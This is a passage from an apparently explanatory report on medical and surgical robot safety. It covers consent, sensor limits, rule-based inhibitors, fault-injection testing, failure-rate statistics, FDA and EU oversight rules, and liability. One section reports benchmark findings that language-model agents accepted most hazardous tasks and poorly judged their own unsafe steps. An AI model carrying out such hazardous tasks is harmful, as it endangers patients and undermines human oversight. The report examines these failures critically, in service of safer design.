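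Chappell and Teven say the surgeon must explain which parts of the surgery are automated and what the surgeon will do during them. If Ms A still refuses the robot, the surgeon should respect her decision, even if the robot gets better results.

Ms A has also had an appendectomy and two caesareans, which can leave scar tissue. Suppose she agrees to let the robot remove her omentum, and it finds scar tissue joining the omentum to her bowel. Her consent doesn't clearly extend to automated cutting beside the bowel, and nobody can ask her while she is unconscious. The robot should stop and let the surgeon decide whether to continue by hand.

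Hooker and Kim's rule for notifying a doctor works because the patient has agreed to a specific response to a specific event. A surgeon could similarly ask the patient beforehand whether the robot may continue if it meets scar tissue or unexpected bleeding. This would cover common complications, but a form listing every possible complication would be too long for most patients to understand.

### Conditions the sensors can't detect

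Even a well-written rule fails if the robot can't detect when it applies. Parkinson's disease often makes people speak quietly, so Shim and Arkin's robot might treat a talkative patient as withdrawn. It might also say "Let's calm down now," one of its lines for angry patients, to a patient who is shouting in pain.

Shim and Arkin recognise that their seat sensor can register a patient as absent when the patient has only shifted position. They have the robot wait before responding, which prevents some false alarms but delays its reaction if the patient has left the seat and fallen. They left out subtler signals, such as slight changes in a patient's phrasing, because robots could not reliably detect them at the time.

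Rules for surgical robots can also miss cases when they rely on physical signs. A rule might treat a fast heartbeat as a warning of blood loss, but patients who take beta blockers can bleed heavily without their heart speeding up much. Chappell and Teven warn that an algorithm may be less reliable than human judgement for a particular patient when vital signs or blood chemistry change suddenly. Rules about where a robot may cut also depend on its map of the anatomy, which can be wrong.

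Adding more rules doesn't help if the robot lacks the measurements required to apply them. The designer has to add a sensor, have the robot ask a person for the information, or keep the robot out of situations where the missing information matters.

### The case for written rules

The main alternative to written rules is to let a trained model judge each situation, but the evidence for this approach is not encouraging. Dong and colleagues describe SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 tasks. The most cautious of the original systems rejected only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. Those results are from 2024, but the models in the 2026 RoboRisk tests also caused harm. Dong and colleagues add that models are poor at judging their own results, so they may not correct an unsafe step.

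Learned judgement also fails in the cases that written rules miss. A model can't detect a voice too quiet for its microphone, and it may not treat an unfamiliar finding sensibly. It may handle more situations than a list of rules does, but its gaps are harder to find. Anyone who reads Shim and Arkin's six rules can see that their robot hardly monitors the caregiver, but nobody can find an equivalent omission by reading a neural network's weights.

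Written rules also make it easier to establish responsibility. After an accident, investigators can find out which rule applied, who approved it and whether the robot followed it. With a trained model, they may learn only that it produced a bad answer. But a manufacturer could point out that the robot obeyed its rules and leave the hospital to explain why they didn't suit the patient, so someone also has to be responsible for gaps in the rules.

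Rules and learning can be combined. The Andersons' software learns its principle from examples, but the result is a short list of conditions that people can read and correct.

### Rules as outer bounds

Written rules are good at forbidding clear dangers but don't fit individual patients well, so some designs use them only to set limits and let a person or a model choose among the remaining actions. Dong and colleagues describe robot planners in which fixed constraints go directly to the software that calculates movements, and the language model supplies only preferences. A bad suggestion from the model can therefore produce a poor plan but can't remove a limit. Qin and colleagues' system also lets a person override the robot while it is working.

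A hypothetical medicine robot could divide decisions in this way:

| Situation | Fixed rule | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient asks for a dose early | The dispenser stays locked | A clinician decides whether to authorise the dose |
| The patient refuses a vitamin | The robot reminds them once more, then stops | The patient decides whether to take it |
| The patient refuses a drug that is dangerous to miss | The robot notifies a nurse, as the patient agreed beforehand | The nurse and patient discuss what to do |
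| The patient seems confused | The robot holds the dose and calls a nurse | The nurse judges whether the patient can make the decision |

A pharmacist can record in a table, in advance, which doses are dangerous to miss. The robot can then check the table instead of determining whether a refusal is fully autonomous. It may still fail to notice that a patient is confused, so the table reduces the need for judgement but doesn't remove it.

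The outer bounds can also be wrong for some patients. Someone who has taken strong opioids for years may need a dose that would be dangerous for most people, and a fixed maximum could leave them in severe pain. If staff can bypass the maximum by pressing a button, they may do so routinely, as they did with the extra-dose button on Sedasys. It would be better for a clinician to set a different maximum for that patient before treatment, have a second clinician confirm it, and give it an expiry date. The planning software should not be able to make this change.

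Exceptions can help designers improve the rules. The Andersons' software detects a contradiction when two cases have identical scores but ethicists give different verdicts. If both verdicts are correct, the case descriptions must omit something important, and the software prompts the ethicist to add it. A hospital could review its robot's exceptions similarly. If the robot recorded the same facts about two patients, but nurses accepted one patient's refusal and challenged the other's, the nurses probably used information that the robot didn't have.

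The rules also have to cover what happens when nobody answers. Jones and Bramstedt ask whether an uncertain robot would freeze during surgery or decide without the surgeon, and a designer should settle this before the operation. A medicine robot can keep the dose locked and call another nurse. A surgical robot should go to the safe state for the step it is on, and the hospital should not let it start unless someone in the room can take over.

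## Testing the inhibitors and satisfying a regulator

An inhibitor can fail to stop a harmful action, or it can stop a good one. Testers have to count both errors at every stage, because an inhibitor that halted the robot at every step would catch every hazard but never let it finish an operation.

The cheapest and safest tests should come first, so that engineers find most faults before the robot touches a patient.

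| Stage | What testers do | Failure to stop | Needless stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | Prove properties of the monitor's rules for every input | An input over a limit leads to "continue" | An input within all limits leads to a stop |
| Simulation | Break sensors, data links and software on purpose | The simulated tool crosses a limit | The robot stops in a run with no fault |
| Phantoms | Run the real robot on artificial organs | The cut goes too far, as measured afterwards | Friction, glare or sensor noise stops the robot |
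| Animals | Operate on living tissue | The animal has an injury the monitor should have prevented | Normal breathing or bleeding stops the robot |
| Supervised patients | Operate with a surgeon ready to take over | The surgeon has to step in because the monitor didn't | The surgeon finds nothing wrong and resumes |

The FDA suggests a similar mix. Agler lists several ways to reduce the risks of autonomy: bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, algorithm validation and human factors tests, which study how people use a device. Proofs and simulated faults could both count as algorithm validation.

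### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody tested. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people, for example on an assembly line. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The proofs apply directly to the code that runs, so nobody has to show that a separate program matches the proved design.

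The monitor receives the person's distance from the robot, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal. The user sets a warning distance, a shorter stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. The monitor first assigns a risk level based on distance. The other inputs can raise this level but never lower it.

| Reading | Risk level | Actions the policy allows | Action the monitor picks |
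| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody present, or person far enough away | Safe | All four | Continue |
| Person within the warning distance, or speed too high | Warning | Slow down or either kind of stop | Slow down |
| Person within the stop distance, or force too high | Danger | Either kind of stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency signal | Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Rashid proves three main properties for every possible combination of settings and readings:

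- The monitor picks only actions that the policy allows at the current risk level.
- If the monitor lets the robot continue, it has assessed the risk as "safe".
- No allowed action is less restrictive than the one the monitor picks.

The proof covers both failures to stop (the second property) and needless stops (the third). But both properties depend on the monitor's own risk assessment. If a surgical version received a map that put an artery 6 mm away when it was 1 mm away, the monitor could assess the risk as "safe" and let the robot continue, and all three properties would still hold.

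The proofs don't show that the settings are sensible either, since they hold whether the maximum force is set to 5 newtons or 5,000. Rashid leaves justifying the thresholds to the user.

The monitor also assesses each set of readings without considering earlier ones, so the proofs don't establish that a stop stays latched after the fault disappears. A designer could prove this separately for the latching rule described earlier, which keeps a stopped robot stopped at the next step unless someone resets it. Applying the rule at each later step shows that the robot stays stopped until someone resets it.

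Surgery would also require changes to the policy. LeanSafeHRC allows an emergency stop at every risk level, which is reasonable on an assembly line but could be dangerous while a robot is sealing a blood vessel. Rashid notes that applications with different policies need new proofs.

The three main properties are fairly simple, and with four risk levels and four actions, a person could check the policy table by hand. The proofs are still useful because they rule out coding mistakes that make the program depart from its table, and engineers can rerun them after every change. They do not show whether a real arm stops on command. Rashid ran the monitor on seven written scenarios, without a physical robot or live sensors.

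### Breaking the robot on purpose

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately to see how the system responds. It tests what the proof takes for granted, such as correct readings and a working connection to the arm. For a robot like the one that removes kidney tumours, testers could:

- freeze the camera picture while the tissue keeps moving
- shift the software's map of the tumour by a few millimetres
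- make the force sensor read zero
- delay each stop command by half a second, in which time a tool moving at 2 mm/s travels 1 mm
- crash the monitor in the middle of a cut

The last test matters because a crashed monitor can't stop the arm. One remedy is a watchdog, a simple circuit that stops the arm if the monitor's regular signal is missing. If the monitor signals 100 times a second and the watchdog acts after three missed signals, a tool moving at 2 mm/s travels only about 0.06 mm before the watchdog reacts.

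Testers should vary the size of each fault instead of trying only extreme ones. Suppose a monitor compares the camera's map with ultrasound and stops the robot if they differ by more than 3 mm. Any monitor of this kind should catch a 10 mm shift. Shifts of 2.5 and 3.5 mm are more informative, because sensor noise may sometimes make the monitor stop the robot at 2.5 mm or miss a shift of 3.5 mm.

Each test run with a fault also needs a matching run without it, to measure how often the inhibitor stops the robot needlessly. Some runs should include unusual but legitimate behaviour by the operator. Students who edited settings in unusual ways kept triggering the Therac-20's protective circuits, and deliberately testing such edits might have exposed the same software fault before it killed patients treated with the Therac-25.

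The supervisor needs the planted-error test described earlier, with good plans mixed among the bad ones. Agler lists automation bias as a separate risk from "automation rejection", in which users distrust a sound recommendation. A test that contains only bad plans would not detect automation rejection.

Simulation can include only the faults that engineers think of, which is the main reason to continue to physical tests.

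### How many trials are enough

A perfect record in a few trials is weak evidence. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

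| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% |
| 77 | 3.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The first two rows match the kidney robot's eight successful operations and the 77 cuts it made in them. The 3.8% figure is valid only if the cuts are independent, and they probably aren't. Cuts in the same operation share a kidney model, a camera setup and a neural network, so a problem that spoils one cut may also spoil others.

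A standard correction for this divides the number of cuts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of cuts per operation and *ρ* measures how similar the results within an operation are. Here *m* is about 9.6. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 77 cuts count as about 28 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 10%. If *ρ* is 1, they count as only eight, and the limit is 31% again. The robot also used only four kidney models. If success depended entirely on the model, there would be four independent trials and the limit would be 53%.

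The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, so these figures measure how well the robot and its supervisor did together, not how well the robot would do alone.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 trials if none fail, about 4,700 if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail. The manufacturer should choose the number of trials in advance, because it can pass by luck if it keeps testing until the results look good.

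The same arithmetic applies to the study that could have removed the requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site when Sedasys was used. If Sedasys had passed with one rescue among 7,430 patients, the study would have shown that fewer than about 1 in 1,570 patients needed such a rescue.

### Counting the right trials

An inhibitor can fail to stop a robot only when the robot is doing something that should be stopped. Three thousand uneventful operations in which the robot never triggered an interlock would therefore show almost nothing about whether that interlock would stop it when needed.

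Suppose a patient's leg shifts dangerously in 1 operation in 200. A manufacturer would need about 600,000 operations to see 3,000 shifts, but it could inject shifts in 3,000 tests on a simulator or many hundreds on a phantom. If the monitor caught all of 299 realistic injected shifts, its miss rate would probably be below 1%. At 1 shift in 200 operations, the monitor would then miss a shift in fewer than 1 operation in 20,000. This assumes that the 1 in 200 estimate is right and that real shifts are no harder to detect than injected ones.

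Needless stops are easier to measure because every operation without a hazard can be used to test for them. They can also far outnumber correct stops. If 5 operations in 1,000 involve a hazard, and a monitor catches 99% of hazards but stops needlessly in 2% of the other operations, staff will see about 5 correct stops and 20 needless ones per 1,000 operations.

A designer can use the two error rates to choose the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose again that hazards occur in 1 operation in 200, and that a missed hazard does 1,000 units of harm. The table compares two hypothetical settings when a needless stop does 20 units of harm, perhaps because the patient is bleeding, and when it does 1 unit.

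| Setting | Hazards missed | Needless stops | Expected loss per operation, stop costs 20 | Expected loss per operation, stop costs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 1% | 5% | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Less sensitive | 5% | 0.5% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The less sensitive monitor misses five times as many hazards, so it is the better choice only when a needless stop would have serious consequences. A robot could therefore use different settings at different stages of an operation.

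### From phantoms to patients

Phantoms expose problems with the real hardware, such as slow brakes, friction and reflections that interfere with the camera. Testers can also cut a phantom open and measure exactly where the tool went. They should make artificial organs move during tests, since a monitor that works on a still kidney may constantly stop the robot when the kidney moves with breathing.

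Animal studies are too small to establish a low failure rate. After 20 operations without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 14%. The studies are meant to find problems that engineers didn't put into the simulator or phantom, so they should add each new problem to the simulator as an injected fault.

In the first human test, a surgeon can operate by hand while the monitor runs in the background and records when it would have stopped a robot. This gives an early estimate of how often the monitor would stop a robot needlessly, at little risk to the patient. The test is less useful for estimating how often the monitor would fail to stop a robot when it should, because a surgeon's movements differ from the robot's.

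Once the robot operates on patients, a careful surgeon can hide the monitor's failures by stepping in first. Counting only injuries would therefore overstate how well the monitor works. The manufacturer should record every intervention, then replay the data in simulation to see whether the monitor would have acted in time.

A software update can make earlier test results out of date, particularly if it retrains a neural network. The American surgeons' society SAGES (2025) points out that regulators designed device classes for products with fixed functions, so the classes fit poorly with instruments that combine hardware and AI. The FDA now lets manufacturers agree on some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. For an inhibitor, such a plan could require the manufacturer to repeat every fault-injection test before releasing each update.

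### What the FDA asks for

The FDA released draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026. Kelly reports that the 50-page document covers latency, control of instrument motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. It appears to be the first formal guidance on these robots from the FDA's device centre, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post by Medmarc, which insures device makers.

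The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, though the FDA thinks some of its recommendations may be relevant to them.

A robot that cuts by itself after a surgeon approves each plan is hard to classify, because it is supervised but many people would also call it autonomous. Medmarc adds that the draft describes the robots it covers as teleoperated, which doesn't fit a machine that mills bone to a plan. A manufacturer of either kind should ask the FDA which rules apply before designing its trials. Agler's slides give 70 days for written feedback on such a question.

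Autonomy can also change how a device reaches the market. Most moderate-risk devices need only a 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Agler warns that a device that becomes autonomous may need premarket approval, which requires evidence that it is safe and effective. Not every device with some autonomy needs this approval. Moon Surgical's Maestro, which moves its own camera, has a 510(k) number.

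The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices on 2 and 3 December. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop's aim as learning about users' experience and exchanging ideas that could help evaluate benefits and risks. The agenda included terminology, technical questions and future policy, so the FDA was still gathering views on what "autonomous" should mean.

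There is little early coverage of the discussion. *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (2026), from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. It describes their autonomous capabilities as "accelerated by developments in multiple fields". The total is a poor measure of the FDA's experience with autonomy, because Lee and colleagues found only seven robots above level 1 among those cleared from 2015 to 2023.

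Industry groups want the draft guidance to be more flexible. In a letter of 23 November, AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, asked the FDA to make it more risk-based and less prescriptive, as Struck (2026) reported for Targeted News Service. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also wants a more risk-based approach, and clearer expectations for cybersecurity and training, according to another report by Struck (2026). *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, appears from its headline to describe similar requests.

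If the FDA accepts tests that inject faults into a validated simulator as evidence for an inhibitor, a manufacturer can run the thousands of trials needed to show a low failure rate. If the agency wants most of the evidence from animals, no manufacturer could realistically show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A less prescriptive document could let each manufacturer concentrate on its robot's worst hazards, but could also make it harder to compare one robot's stop with another's.

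*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robot guidance is among the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Developers may build autonomous robots before the FDA issues that guidance. Medmarc notes that in August ARPA-H, a US government research agency, announced up to $175.3 million for autonomous surgical systems, including robots that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

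### Human oversight under EU law

The EU has already written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate to the system, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
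- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

University of Verona's *Workshop at ICRA 2024* (2024), a page for surgical roboticists, describes the Act as requiring continuous human supervision. Article 14 is more flexible, requiring oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A person with diabetes may not need to watch an insulin pump all night, but a surgeon probably does need to watch a robot working near an artery. The Verona page also points out that the duty to intervene creates a design problem, because a surgical robot must switch smoothly between autonomous tasks and the surgeon's control.

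Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the supervisor must catch. A robot with a clear screen and a working stop button could meet much of the list even if surgeons approved most of its bad plans. But a regulator could point to the word "effectively" as a reason to ask for better evidence, which a test with planted errors would provide.

The AI Act applies alongside the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already requires manufacturers to reduce risks, provide clinical evidence and show that benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Under the Act, AI generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment under the medical rules. Most surgical robots and closed-loop drug pumps need one. The assessor, known as a notified body, can check both sets of requirements in one procedure, and the manufacturer can keep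 one set of technical documents.

A hardware speed limit doesn't count as AI under the EU AI Act. A monitor that only applies rules written by people probably doesn't either, although the learned planner it monitors would. Even if the monitor isn't AI, the manufacturer still has to test it under the Medical Device Regulation.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has delayed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the new dates. For AI that serves as a safety component in medical devices and other regulated products, the high-risk requirements now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, the date moved from 2 August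 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the European Parliament's summary, the delay should allow time to prepare standards and support measures.

The requirements may also change before 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a new mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements where they overlap with sector rules, including those for medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation is also being revised, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the reform the European Commission proposed in December 2025. A manufacturer starting a long trial now should probably design for Article 14 anyway, since adding a stop or takeover procedure later could mean repeating the tests.

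### Who is liable after an approval

A supervisor's approval doesn't transfer all legal responsibility from the manufacturer to the surgeon. The details differ between countries, but courts usually ask a different question about each party:

- **Surgeon:** would a reasonably careful surgeon have approved this action with the same information?
- **Hospital:** did it train staff, maintain the robot and provide someone able to take over? A hospital may also be liable for the negligence of the surgeons it employs.
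- **Manufacturer:** did a defect in the robot's design, production or warnings cause the injury?

Suppose a supervised robot cuts into a kidney tumour after the surgeon approved the plan. The facts could point to any of the three.

| What investigators find | Who is most likely to be liable |
| --- | --- |
| The plan on the screen ran through tumour that the surgeon could see | Surgeon |
| The software misplaced a hidden tumour and the screen showed a safe margin | Manufacturer |
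| The hospital assigned a surgeon who had never trained on the robot | Hospital, perhaps with the surgeon |
| The screen showed a warning, but earlier ones had nearly all been false | Manufacturer and surgeon, in shares that a court would have to decide |

In the last case, if the manufacturer's own tests showed that supervisors missed 60% of planted errors, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that it had expected approval to prevent the accident. An injured patient could argue that a safer design, such as a hard limit, was available. The test results would help the manufacturer if they showed that it had found and corrected the weakness.

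In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks many state-law claims that a device's design or labelling was unsafe. A 510(k) clearance generally gives manufacturers much less protection. If a robot's autonomy means it needs premarket approval, its manufacturer would have to provide more evidence before selling it but might face fewer lawsuits afterwards. Injured patients would then have more reason to sue the surgeon and the hospital.

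The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that manufacturers put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A patient has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely. If a defect and a surgeon's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the surgeon or hospital.

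Under either system, it helps to know what the surgeon saw. The robot should record the plan, the image it was based on, any warnings, the time between the request and the approval, and the movements that followed. A record that contains only "approved" would make it hard to tell a careless surgeon from one who saw a misleading display.
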